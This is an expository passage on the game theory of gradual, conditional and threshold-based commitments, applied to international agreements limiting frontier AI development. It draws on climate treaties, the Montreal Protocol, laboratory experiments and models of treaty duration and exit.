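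In one version, a party's payoff per round is its rival's level minus half the square of its own. The two do best together when both are at level 1, which gives each of them 0.5 per round. But if they agree to jump straight there and one party stays at 0, that party gets 1 in every future round, because its rival cannot go back. Each party would rather be the one that stays at 0, so neither jumps.

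Reversible cooperation would not have this problem. Suppose each party values a payoff next round at 80 percent of the same payoff now. If the rival could drop back to 0 after being cheated, the cheater would get 1 once and nothing afterward, whereas keeping the agreement would be worth 2.5 in total. When cooperation is irreversible, the rival loses that punishment and can only threaten to withhold further increases, a point Schelling made in 1960.

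A party will therefore take a step only if it expects a further one in return, so no step can be the last. In Lockwood and Thomas's solution, cooperation keeps rising by ever smaller amounts and never reaches its limit. With the 80 percent discount, the best path the parties can sustain starts at 0.4, continues to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, and reaches only 0.69 by the tenth round.

That path approaches 0.8, which is below the efficient level of 1. When payoffs change smoothly, the last increases toward the efficient level add almost nothing to the joint gain, but a party can still gain substantially by skipping its own. Above 0.8, each step would have to be larger than the one before to make the previous step worth taking, so the path could never level off. The final loss is small in this example, since each party gets 0.48 per round at a level of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The slow start loses more,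 because the first round brings only 0.32. With more patient parties, the path starts higher and comes closer to full cooperation.

Lockwood and Thomas also considered steps that a party can reverse slightly. This makes cheating more attractive but also makes punishment more severe, and they found that a small amount of reversibility helps cooperation overall. So a bloc that wants to give up some of its chips might do better to put them in sealed storage than to destroy them. The rival would still see a real sacrifice, and would know that the bloc could put the chips back into use if the rival cheated.

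Experimental evidence supports raising the stakes gradually, though it comes from a different kind of game. *One Step at a Time* (2020) tested groups that could succeed only if everyone contributed. Groups whose required contributions rose slowly did better at high stakes than groups that started with high stakes or jumped to them after a few easy rounds. AI safety is similar if a single reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster.

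### When an offer becomes the new starting point

A party may have another reason to concede slowly, even when it could legally withdraw its offer. Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, study negotiations in which each concession improves what the other side would get if the talks ended. If ending the talks is wasteful, the possibility of ending them forces both sides to concede gradually. A company that offers regulators 30 days of testing before each release risks improving what the regulators would get without a deal, since legislators may treat the offer as a minimum if the talks fail.

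*On the Role of Arbitration in Negotiations* (Compte and Jehiel, 1995), an earlier version of the idea, shows how large a concession can be. Two parties divide 100 units by taking turns giving up parts to each other. Either can call an arbitrator, who lets each side keep what it has received and splits the rest equally. If the arbitrator is called, each party loses a fixed amount, say 5 units.

Suppose A concedes 30 of the 100 units at the start. Before conceding, A could have called the arbitrator and received half of the total minus the cost of 5, or 45. After the concession, B can call the arbitrator and receive the 30 units plus half of the remaining 70, minus the same cost, or 60. These amounts add up to 105, which is more than the 100 available, so at least one party would do better with the arbitrator. The sum stays within 100 only if A concedes 20 or less. In general, no sensible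 concession exceeds four times what arbitration costs each party.

A complete agreement therefore takes at least five rounds in this example. If arbitration cost 2.5 units instead, the limit would fall to 10 and the minimum would rise to ten rounds. Cheaper arbitration can slow the talks. If it is cheap enough, the parties go straight to the arbitrator, and if it is too expensive for anyone to use, they settle in two rounds. At costs between these extremes, each party may also refuse to concede first and wait for the other.

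Negotiations on frontier AI have no arbitrator with such powers. The closest equivalents are a legislature, a group of mediating states, or the next round of talks, each of which might start from the last offers made. The effect would be weaker if they ignored past offers. A party could try to protect itself by stating that its offer lapses when the talks end, but observers would still know what it had been willing to accept.

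### An exchange of AI safeguards in four steps

Suppose blocs A and B want to exchange four safeguards that neither can fully take back, because adopting a safeguard reveals information. Each safeguard benefits the other bloc 2.5 times as much as it harms the bloc that adopts it. The blocs act at the same time, check each other's compliance, and stop if either has cheated. These numbers are illustrative.

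| Safeguard that both blocs adopt | Cost to each bloc, and the most it can lose at this step | Value to the other bloc | Total gain or loss if the other bloc cheats here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count the chips in every large data center | 8 | 20 | −8 |
| Each bloc hands over its records of serious safety failures | 4 | 10 | +8 |
| Sealed meters report how much computing each center does | 2 | 5 | +16 |
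| Each bloc shares its plans for shutting down a dangerous system | 1 | 2.5 | +20 |

Either bloc could lose 15 units if they exchanged everything at once, but at most 8 if they exchanged in stages. By the second step, each would have gained 12 units from the first, so it would still be 8 units ahead if its rival cheated then.

The order also gives each bloc a reason to continue, though not quite a strong enough one at the first step. Suppose that waiting one step reduces the value of later gains by 20 percent. A bloc that cheats at the first step saves 8 units but loses the three remaining steps, which are worth about 7.5 to it at that point. The fourth step is the weak point because nothing follows it, so a bloc saves 1 unit by skipping it. If both blocs expect this, neither has a later gain to protect at the third step, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier step.

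Something outside the exchange has to deter cheating at the last step. If a bloc that cheated there would lose slightly more than 1 unit in reputation, the whole sequence holds. What remains is then worth just over 8 units at the first step, just over 4 at the second and just over 2 at the third, in each case slightly more than the bloc would save by cheating. A single exchange of all four safeguards would hold only if cheating led to a reputational loss of more than 15 units, and four equal steps would require a loss of more than 3.75.

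This is why the steps shrink. The proportions come from Lockwood and Thomas's solution for cases in which costs and benefits rise in proportion to the level of cooperation. But the parties in their model already understand each other's motives. If A fears that B may be hostile, A will be reluctant to risk 8 units on the first step. Kydd's model supports starting with a smaller trial, large enough to tempt a cheater into revealing itself. Osgood's steps also start small and grow. A cautious sequence might therefore begin with a modest test of intentions, continue with the largest exchange, and finish with smaller ones.

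The example treats the blocs as equals, as Lockwood and Thomas do. If A is ahead, it might lose 12 units from a chip count while B loses only 4. The blocs could still proceed if they matched steps by value, for example by having B hand over more of its safety records in return. But they would also have to agree on what each safeguard is worth, which gives each bloc an incentive to exaggerate its own losses.

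### When the technology moves faster than the steps

Every step takes time to carry out and check. Meanwhile, new models can make the agreed safeguards less useful, and the danger the blocs wanted to prevent may arrive before they finish. Suppose the safeguards lose half their remaining value every six months. Lockwood and Thomas's formula then gives the largest share of a full set of safeguards that the blocs can exchange if only the promise of further steps secures each step.

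| Time between steps | Share exchanged at the first step | Share exchanged after four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 55% | 96% |
| 3 months | 43% | 90% |
| 6 months | 20% | 59% |
| 9 months | 0% | 0% |

Slow checking delays the exchange and also makes each step smaller, because the reward for taking a step comes later and is worth less by then. If the gap between steps is more than about eight months, the promise of further steps isn't enough to support any exchange. With a six-month gap, the fourth step comes a year and a half after the first, and about two fifths of the safeguards are still missing after it. A developer might build a new frontier data center in the six months between two steps.

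Faster verification shortens the wait between steps and allows larger ones. Inspectors who can read a meter every day could support a quicker exchange of concessions than a commission that reports once a year. But some safeguards can't be checked quickly, and having only some safeguards in place may give little protection if one unrestrained training run could cause a catastrophe.

Governments facing that danger could immediately agree to a temporary freeze on training and exchange the irreversible safeguards while it lasts. The freeze would not need to build up in small steps, because each side could resume training if it caught the other cheating. But each would have to detect a forbidden training run before the run gave the other side a decisive lead.

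## Pledges among many parties: open, conditional and with participation thresholds

If blocs A and B froze their largest training runs, a third developer would be safer without stopping any of its own. With more than two parties, each has a reason to let the others hold back while it continues.

Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, each decide whether to restrain their frontier AI development. For each bloc that does, all three gain 8 units each, but the bloc that restrains its development also loses 12.

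| Who holds back | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | −4 | 8 | 8 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| All three | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A bloc loses 4 units by holding back, whatever the others do. So none of them holds back, although each would get 12 units if they all did.

A unilateral pledge does not change this. If A makes one, B gets 8 units by doing nothing and only 4 by following. The pledge may even make B less likely to hold back. Suppose B's leaders lose 6 units from public alarm for as long as no bloc acts. B would then rather hold back alone, at −4, than do nothing, at −6. But if A acts first and the alarm fades, B can do nothing and get 8.

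Early terms can also constrain parties that join later. If A and B have already settled whom an agreement covers and how to measure compliance, C must either accept rules it did not write or stay out. A and B may be reluctant to reopen a text that took them years to agree on. Governments have faced all of these problems in climate diplomacy.

### The Berlin Mandate and the Kyoto Protocol

Under the United Nations climate convention of 1992, developed countries, which are listed in an annex, should take the lead in cutting emissions. In April 1995, the convention's members met in Berlin and agreed to negotiate stronger commitments. Under their decision, the Berlin Mandate, negotiators were to set numerical limits for developed countries and "not introduce any new commitments" for developing ones. Morrissey (1996) reprints the mandate in *Global Climate Change*, a report for the US Congress.

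The members justified the exemption for developing countries on the grounds that developed countries had produced most past and current emissions, and that emissions per person in developing countries were still fairly low. But they settled the exemption before agreeing on any figure for the developed countries' own cuts. American negotiators could therefore no longer offer deeper cuts at home in exchange for limits in China or India.

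Morrissey reports that many members of Congress objected to the unequal treatment. The US government nevertheless endorsed legally binding targets in July 1996, and proposed discussing limits for developing countries only after the main agreement.

In July 1997, five months before the final talks in Kyoto, the US Senate responded with *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It cited the Berlin Mandate's exemption for developing countries and set two conditions. The United States should not sign a treaty that limited developed countries' emissions unless developing countries also accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" for the same period, and it should not sign one that would seriously harm the US economy. The resolution passed 95 to 0, with five senators not voting.

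The resolution had no legal force, but the president needed the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty. If the senators meant what they said, there was no zone of possible agreement on a treaty the United States would ratify, because the Senate insisted on new limits for developing countries that those countries would not accept.

In Kyoto, the United States still accepted a cut of 7 percent, mostly measured from 1990 and averaged over 2008 to 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*. Developing countries accepted no new limits and blocked an article that would have let them adopt limits voluntarily. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing two objections that closely matched the Senate's conditions.

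It is unclear how much of this can be blamed on the Berlin Mandate. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* claims that the US never ratified Kyoto because it violated the resolution. Heritage is a conservative think tank and was arguing against a new treaty, and its explanation is incomplete, because the senators also objected to the expense. US emissions were already well above their 1990 level, so reaching the target of 7 percent below that level required a much larger cut from where emissions were heading. Nobody knows whether 67 senators would have voted for that even if India and China had accepted limits. Developing countries might well have refused limits in 1997 even without the Berlin Mandate.

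Later events also suggest that the exemption was not the only obstacle. Developing countries had made pledges under the Paris Agreement of 2015, and the United States withdrew from it anyway. Biniaz notes in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that the resolution also applied to later climate agreements and influenced the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations. But it apparently played no part when the Trump administration considered whether to stay in the Paris Agreement.

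The mandate appears to have made a difficult ratification harder. It removed the most obvious trade from the talks and gave opponents of the treaty an argument that no senator voted against. The evidence doesn't show that the United States would have ratified the treaty without the mandate.

The exemption also outlasted the circumstances that had justified it. Morrissey reports that critics complained the negotiators had made no provision for moving fast-growing economies onto the list of developed countries. South Korea joined the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 1996 but had no emissions target under Kyoto. Neither did China, by then the world's second-largest emitter. An agreement on frontier AI that exempted particular countries or companies by name could become outdated much faster. It would stay relevant longer if it covered any developer that used more than a set amount of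 compute.

### Europe's offer of 20 or 30 percent

The European Union tried to combine an early move with an incentive for others. In March 2007 its leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20 percent by 2020, whatever other countries did. They would raise the cut to 30 percent if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The extra 10 percentage points were a *conditional pledge*, which takes effect only if named others do something comparable.

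The EU wrote the 20 percent target into law before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009. The United States then offered a cut of about 17 percent from its 2005 level, or only about 4 percent from its 1990 level. China offered to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output. The EU had set no formula for deciding whether these efforts were comparable, and the offers used different base years and different measures.

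European governments never agreed that other countries had met the condition. In 2010 the European Commission reopened the question because the recession had lowered emissions, and it now estimated the yearly cost of the 20 percent cut at €48 billion instead of €70 billion. Britain, France and Germany had ministers who favored 30 percent, while Poland resisted deeper cuts. The EU formally kept its conditional offer but never raised its target to 30 percent. In 2014 it agreed on an unconditional target of at least 40 percent by 2030.

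EU emissions were about 24 percent below their 1990 level in 2019 and about 31 percent below it in 2020, when the pandemic helped reduce them. Europe therefore easily beat its unilateral pledge, but the extra cuts were not a response to other countries matching that pledge.

Europe's early 20 percent pledge gave up some leverage, but there is little sign that holding it back would have changed the US or Chinese position, so it would be unfair to blame the pledge for the weak result in Copenhagen. The US government could not promise more than it thought Congress would pass, and Congress then failed to pass a climate law. China was unwilling to cap emissions that were still growing quickly.

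A more basic weakness was that the conditional part offered other countries very little. Ten percent of Europe's 1990 emissions was roughly 1 percent of the world's annual total at the time, and no large country would reorganize its economy for that. Europe had also already achieved most of the unconditional cut, with 2009 emissions about 17 percent below the 1990 level. A larger conditional share, with a clear test and a deadline, would have given other countries more reason to respond.

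Australia, like Europe, waited for others to act. It promised to cut emissions by 5 percent, or by 15 or 25 percent depending on what others did, and stayed at 5. Japan offered 25 percent if all major economies joined a fair and effective agreement, then dropped the target in 2013. When several parties wait for each other to meet loosely worded conditions, each can keep its lower figure and say that the others have not done enough.

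### How pledge and review works in theory

In the Paris Agreement, governments mostly gave up on making their targets depend on each other. Under *pledge and review*, each government sets its own target and the others examine it afterward. Governments submit new pledges every five years.

*Pledge-and-review bargaining* (Harstad, 2023) models a negotiation in which each party proposes only its own contribution, and all parties must then approve the whole set. If any party refuses, they all try again later. The threat of refusal gives each party some reason to offer more than it would alone, but only if the parties are uncertain how well the others can tolerate delay.

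Suppose A expects B to pledge 5 units of restraint. Each unit is worth 1 to A and leaves B worse off by 0.5 on balance. B pledges only 4. If everyone knows that A would lose 2 from a delay, A will accept, because holding out for the missing unit would gain it only 1. B can therefore safely offer less. The same reasoning then applies to the pledge of 4, and so on, until B offers only what it would have done anyway.

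Now suppose A would lose anywhere from 0 to 4 units from a delay, and B doesn't know how much. There is a 25 percent chance that A would lose less than 1 unit, in which case A would refuse. If B would lose 3 units from a delay, pledging 4 units instead of 5 saves B at most 0.5 but carries an expected loss of 0.75, so B does better to pledge the full 5.

The pressure is weaker if delays that do little harm to one party also do little harm to the other. Suppose a delay always harms A and B by the same amount. A then refuses only when the delay would harm each of them by less than 1 unit, and in those cases the harm to each averages half a unit. B's expected loss from falling short is now 0.125, so B cuts its pledge.

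In Harstad's solution, each party chooses its pledge as if it gave some weight to the others' payoffs. The weight rises with uncertainty about delay and falls when the parties' tolerances for delay tend to rise and fall together. Because the weights differ from one pledge to the next, other pledges would generally leave every party better off. The model fits a negotiation in which a party can refuse to sign the whole agreement better than it fits Paris, where no government had a formal veto over another's target.

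One advantage of modest pledges is that more countries are willing to make them. Suppose ten countries are deciding how much to cut. Each unit that any country cuts adds 1 to every country's payoff, and cutting x units lowers a country's own payoff by x²/2. Acting alone, each country cuts 1 unit. If a group negotiates joint targets, each member cuts as many units as the group has members, because every member benefits from each unit cut. Suppose that under pledge and review, each member gives the other members' payoffs 30 percent of the weight it gives its own.

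| Arrangement | Members | Cut by each member | Total cuts by all ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | – | 10 |
| Joint targets | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Pledge and review | 7 | 2.8 | 22.6 |
| Joint targets that no country can leave | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Joint targets attract only three members because each member must cut more as the group grows. A fourth member would get 14 units by staying and 15.5 by leaving, since leaving would reduce its burden far more than its benefits. Pledge and review keeps seven members, and their smaller cuts add up to more, but still to less than a quarter of what all ten could achieve together.

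Harstad's *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining: From Kyoto to Paris* (2023) develops this comparison in a fuller model that includes investment in technology. In an earlier summary, Harstad (2018) describes Kyoto as deep but narrow and Paris as broad but shallow. He concludes that benefits reserved for members, such as easier trade, are useful mainly because they let a group negotiate ambitious joint targets without losing too many members. Broad participation is less useful for frontier AI, where only a few parties matter. Fifty modest pledges from countries that train no frontier models would not make up for a weak pledge from the United States.

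### What review changes in practice

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether examining each other's pledges makes people contribute more. They divided 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of five. Each student had 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 each and 15 expensive ones worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group.

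The group also faced a disaster that would cost each member €20. The disaster was certain if they contributed 50 or fewer of 100 chips, and its probability fell steadily to zero at 100. Above 50, each additional chip was worth €0.45 to every player, including the value of the lower risk of disaster. A player who contributed an expensive chip therefore lost €0.55, even though the group gained €2.25 from it.

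Each group chose a target, then each player announced a pledge, and then the players contributed in two stages. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. In some groups, players also graded each other on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6. They did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The whole group could see the grades, which did not affect anyone's earnings.

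In every version of the game, groups on average pledged less than their target and contributed less than they had pledged. Review raised targets and pledges but had little effect on contributions. Grading at the end had the largest effect. Players contributed 19 percent more than without any review, and the average risk of disaster fell from 84 to 62 percent, but even that difference in contributions could be due to chance.

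What players based their grades on depended on when they graded each other. Before anyone had contributed, a high pledge earned a good grade because players had nothing else to judge. At the midpoint, grades depended only on contributions. At the end, players who had pledged more got worse grades for the same contributions, since many had not kept their pledges. Similarly, a reviewer of AI safety pledges might learn more from checking what a company did in its last training run than from comparing promises about the next one.

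A few uncooperative players could make a group fail. Six of the 39 groups contributed so little that disaster was certain. These groups averaged 1.66 players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 0.09 in the 11 most successful groups. Players who would have cooperated cut back once they saw others contributing little. Many successful groups made high pledges, but so did some groups that failed.

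Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that review does harm, and recommend combining it with other measures. Their players went through the process for real only once, so they couldn't respond to a bad grade by making a better pledge in the next cycle, as governments can under the Paris Agreement. But the players had perfect information about each other's contributions, which governments lack. Kustova, Dietz and colleagues (2025) found in *The Paris Agreement Turns 10* that governments had largely put the agreement's institutions into operation, but that gaps in ambition and outcomes persisted.

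### Three blocs with conditional pledges

Well-written conditional pledges can achieve more than either unilateral pledges or review. For example, each of the three blocs could pledge to stop training runs above a stated size on March 1 if the other two have accepted the same limit and admitted inspectors by then.

If all three make this pledge, each gets 12 units. If C refuses, the pledges of A and B never take effect, and everyone gets 0. C can no longer benefit from the others' restraint without limiting itself, so its choice is between 12 and 0 rather than between 12 and 16. A also loses nothing if the others do nothing, whereas it would have lost 4 units by pledging unilaterally.

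A treaty can do the same with a *participation threshold*, the number or weight of parties that must join before the treaty binds any of them. Here the threshold is all three parties.

Vague wording can undo this. If the pledges require only "comparable efforts", each bloc could adopt a token measure, such as a safety review that delays nothing. The measure places a burden of 3 units on the bloc that adopts it and gives every bloc a benefit of 2. If A and B stop their training runs and C passes off a token measure as comparable, C gets 15 instead of 12, and A and B get 6 each. A and B may accept this because they would get 0 if the deal collapsed. But every bloc can reason in the same way. If all three adopt token measures, each can claim to have kept its pledge, but each gets only 3 units.

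Blocs can also make the opposite mistake and judge others' real efforts inadequate. If each of the three blocs judges for itself and has an independent 20 percent chance of finding the others' efforts insufficient, all the pledges take effect only 51 percent of the time. A condition therefore has to specify the action, the date and who decides whether a party has met it. The date matters because if each bloc waits for the others to stop first, none will stop. The same requirements apply to the conditions about rivals that some AI companies have put into their safety policies.

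Even precise pledges can fail because of one holdout. Suppose C would lose 30 units from restraint instead of 12, perhaps because its economy depends on catching up. Joining would leave C 6 units worse off, so it refuses, and A and B gain nothing. A threshold of two would let A and B go ahead without C and gain 4 units each.

But a lower threshold tempts blocs to stay out even when they could bear the cost of joining. If restraint would really cost C only 12 units, it gets 16 by staying out while A and B hold back, so it might pretend that its cost is 30. A and B could reply that they will act only if all three do, but C may not believe them, because once it has refused, they each gain 4 units by going ahead without it. A high threshold puts pressure on C only if A and B cannot easily lower it later.

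A party whose membership is essential can also demand something in return for joining. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including developed countries that had produced at least 55 percent of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent of those emissions and Russia for about 17 percent. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. In 2001, Russia obtained almost double its original allowance of credits for managing its forests. In 2004, the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified the treaty later that year, and it took effect in February 2005. In the three-bloc example with a threshold of three, C could ask A and B for 11 units each, and they would still do slightly better by accepting than by letting the agreement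 fail.

These difficulties change if a single reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose restraint by all three blocs is worth 24 units to each, and restraint by only one or two is worth nothing. C then has no reason to stay out, since it gets 12 by joining and 0 otherwise. A would still lose 12 units for no benefit if it held back while another bloc did not, but conditional pledges remove that risk. However, if one bloc truly can't accept the limit, the other two have no smaller agreement worth making.

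### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, probably dealt with hold-outs better than any other agreement. In the late 1970s the United States, Canada and Sweden banned most aerosol sprays that used these chemicals, known as CFCs, while the European Community capped its production capacity. When negotiations began, each side wanted the world to adopt the measure it had already taken, and in 1985 they could agree only on a framework treaty without limits. Two years later they agreed to freeze CFC consumption at its 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s.

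The Protocol was to take effect on January 1, 1989, if at least 11 parties accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986 had ratified it. A country that ratified early therefore took on no duties until most of the market had joined. The parties met the threshold on time.

The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They later had to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. From 1993, developing members could no longer export CFCs to non-members, and other members could no longer subtract such exports when calculating their own consumption. A non-member could escape these restrictions by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits.

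The threshold and the trade restrictions reinforce each other. Suppose, in the three-bloc example, that a bloc outside the agreement loses 3 units of trade for every member. If A is the only member, B gets 5 by staying out (8 − 3) and 4 by joining, so it stays out. If A and B are both members, C gets 10 by staying out (16 − 6) and 12 by joining, so it joins. Trade restrictions alone would not have persuaded any bloc to join first or second. With a threshold of two, A and B can join together without risk, and C then joins to avoid losing trade with both.

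The parties also offered rewards. They gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 they set up a fund to pay those countries' additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty by 2009.

The threshold and trade rules may not deserve all the credit, because the problem was easier than climate change in other ways. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. The treaty's design probably mattered most for countries with less to gain, which might otherwise have stayed out and taken over the banned production.

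Advanced chips are the obvious thing to withhold from countries that reject limits on frontier AI, since few companies can make them. But threatening to cut off supply would put little pressure on a country that already cannot buy the best chips, such as China. The United States would have to offer China better access as a reward for joining, and that concession would be hard to reverse once China had the chips.

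### "I will if you will"

A different remedy is to change what the parties negotiate about. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared three ways of negotiating in a laboratory in Munich. Groups of four decided how much to invest in a common project. The players had different amounts of money, and each received between 0.4 and 0.8 for every unit anyone invested, so investing lost the investor money but benefited the group.

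Players first decided whether to take part in the negotiation. In some groups, each participant could then commit only itself, as in the Paris Agreement. In others, participants negotiated a separate figure for each participant, and everyone taking part had to approve the figures, much as governments tried to do in the Kyoto negotiations. In the rest, each participant proposed one minimum investment for everyone, and the lowest proposal became binding on all participants.

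The common minimum makes every commitment conditional on the others. A player who receives 0.4 for each unit anyone invests loses 0.6 if she invests one more unit alone. But if she has made the lowest proposal of the four and raises it by one, all four invest one more unit, and she gains 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6. With three participants she gains 0.2, and with two she loses 0.2. She also can't be exploited by proposing too much, because nobody has to invest more than the lowest proposal. So if at least three players take part, each does best to propose the level she would like everyone to adopt.

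The table shows how much people invested, as a share of the amount that would have been best for the group. The figures cover everyone, including those who stayed out of the negotiation.

| What the players negotiated | Took part when agreements were binding | Invested when agreements were binding | Invested when they were not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's own commitment | 83% | 45% | 34% |
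| A separate figure for each player | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everyone | 82% | 83% | 52% |

A common minimum without enforcement produced about as much investment as the other approaches did with enforcement. Negotiations over separate figures for each player failed more than half the time, although those that succeeded were fairly ambitious, at 87 percent of the best level. Each player wanted the others to pay more. When the players were identical and an equal division was the obvious choice, separate figures worked as well as a common minimum.

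The experiment also gives some reason to distrust unenforced pledges. When players committed only themselves, they promised 40 percent of the best level and invested 45 percent if the commitments were binding, but promised 65 percent and invested 34 percent if they were not.

Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that more parties might change the results. Among nearly 200 countries, the lowest proposal could be close to zero, so they suggest starting with a small group of major economies and using trade measures and financial support to bring in the rest. They propose a minimum carbon price as the common figure.

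The obvious common commitment for AI is a single cap on training compute, but a strict cap would hurt the leader most. If the lowest pledge applies to everyone, the leader would therefore decide how strict the cap is. A minimum standard for safety testing or incident reporting might be easier to start with, because its burden differs less between the parties.

### Sanctions for broken safety promises

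*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies conditional commitments to a race between AI developers. In the model, two developers compete for a large prize. Each either takes expensive safety precautions or skips them and works s times as fast. A developer that skips them risks a disaster that destroys its own winnings.

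In the model, if skipping precautions makes two developers 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), they do better collectively by being careful when the risk of disaster is above 33 percent (1 − 1/s). But a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless prefers to be careful only when the risk is above 78 percent (1 − 1/(3s)). Between those figures, developers skip precautions even though both would be better off if both were careful. Below 33 percent, both do better by skipping them.

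Punishing all risky behavior would help in the middle range but would also slow down harmless innovation. Han and colleagues therefore let two developers choose beforehand whether to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that then breaks its promise is slowed down, either by its rival, which also sets itself back by punishing, or by an outside institution. A developer that refuses to commit isn't punished, but developers willing to commit won't act safely when they face it.

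Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. When punishment was not very efficient, voluntary commitments produced more safety at intermediate levels of risk than punishment alone. They also left developers free to move quickly when the risk was low. Some developers made false promises when punishing them was too difficult. This suggests that a voluntary accord among AI labs needs a penalty that others are able and willing to impose, such as the loss of contracts or access to shared research.

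This theory is at an early stage, and its results depend heavily on its assumptions. The model assumes a large population that learns by imitation, which the handful of companies at the frontier don't resemble, and it is unclear how a company could slow down a rival that had broken its word. The model covers only commitments between two developers and leaves those among larger groups to future work. It also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster harmed everyone, a developer that honestly refused to promise anything could be as dangerous as one that lied, so letting developers refuse would no longer be harmless.

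## How long a commitment should bind, and how parties get out

A longer agreement on AI limits gives each participating government or company more to lose by cheating. But as Fearon showed in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), it also gives each party more reason to hold out for better terms, because those terms will apply for longer.

Suppose bloc A can sign a deal today on B's terms and get 10 units a year more than it would without a deal. If A refuses for a year, B will give in, and A will get 11 units a year instead. The deal loses its value on a fixed date, no matter when the blocs sign it. If A signs and then cheats, it gets 30 units in the first year, but then B finds out and the deal ends.

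| Years until the deal loses its value | A signs now and complies | A holds out for a year, then complies | A signs now and cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 11 | 30 |
| 20 | 200 | 209 | 30 |

A has no reason to delay a two-year deal, but also no reason to comply with it once it is made. A would comply with a 20-year deal, but would rather hold out for better terms first. If A is sure that B will give in, waiting a year for terms that are 10 percent better is worthwhile when the deal would last more than 11 years. If A is unsure, it should hold out over the 20-year deal only if it thinks B is at least 53 percent likely to give in.

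B can reason in the same way, so both may wait. In Fearon's model, two states hold out for the better of two deals, and whichever gives in first gets the worse one. In one of his examples, winning is 20 percent better than giving in, leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, and the states reach agreement within a year 63 percent of the time. If leaders discount the future by only 5 percent, the same formula gives 39 percent, and the average wait rises from one year to two.

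Those figures describe the slowest outcome the model allows. Fearon also concedes that real negotiators can usually split the difference, and that it is unclear from bargaining theory whether longer agreements would still cause longer delays in that case. His argument is stronger where compromise offers are hard to produce, for example because each one needs approval from several ministries.

Fearon warns that the serious negotiations scholars study are mostly ones in which the parties already thought they could enforce a deal. Governments that expect everyone to cheat have little reason to negotiate seriously, and may settle for vague declarations. Hard bargaining over the details of a compute cap might therefore be a better sign than quick agreement on a statement of principles that the parties think they can enforce a deal.

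### What treaty law allows

The parties can write their own rules for leaving a treaty, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies some if they don't. Article 54 lets a party leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 generally rules out withdrawal, as in the earlier example of a compute cap. Where Article 56 does allow withdrawal, the departing party must give at least 12 months' notice. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

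Article 62 lets a party leave a treaty over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks these conditions could be met if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But anyone drafting such a treaty today would foresee that possibility, so a government might struggle to rely on Article 62 if it happened, and an explicit exit clause would be safer.

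### Fixed terms, renegotiation and escape clauses

When states sign an agreement, they often don't know which of them it will favor. In *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025) study arrangements, such as the World Trade Organization, in which members learn whom the rules favor only as disputes arise. Any member can leave at any time.

One remedy is to agree for a limited time and then renegotiate. Suppose a compute cap would produce a joint gain of 20 units a year for 20 years, and blocs A and B each expect to get 10. After two years, they discover that one of them is gaining 26 units a year and the other is losing 6. If they can't change the terms, the loser leaves, and each bloc's expected gain from the whole agreement is only 20 units. If they can reset the terms to give each bloc 10 units a year, the agreement survives and each can expect 200.

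Koremenos (2001) built a formal model of this kind of learning in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*. The more uncertain states are about how an agreement will divide the gains, the more likely they are to limit its duration and plan to renegotiate. But renegotiation is less useful if outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Koremenos calls this variation noise. If serious AI incidents fell by half after a cap took effect, for example, the parties might not know whether the cap, better safety research or luck was responsible. After waiting two years to learn more, they would then bargain again without much new information.

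Koremenos's main case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 for an initial period of 25 years. The United States had wanted a permanent treaty, but some of its European allies objected. By 1995 those allies had dropped their opposition, as *Networked Nonproliferation* recounts, and the remaining resistance came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of states outside the Cold War alliances. The parties made the treaty permanent rather than choosing an alternative such as a series of renewable terms.

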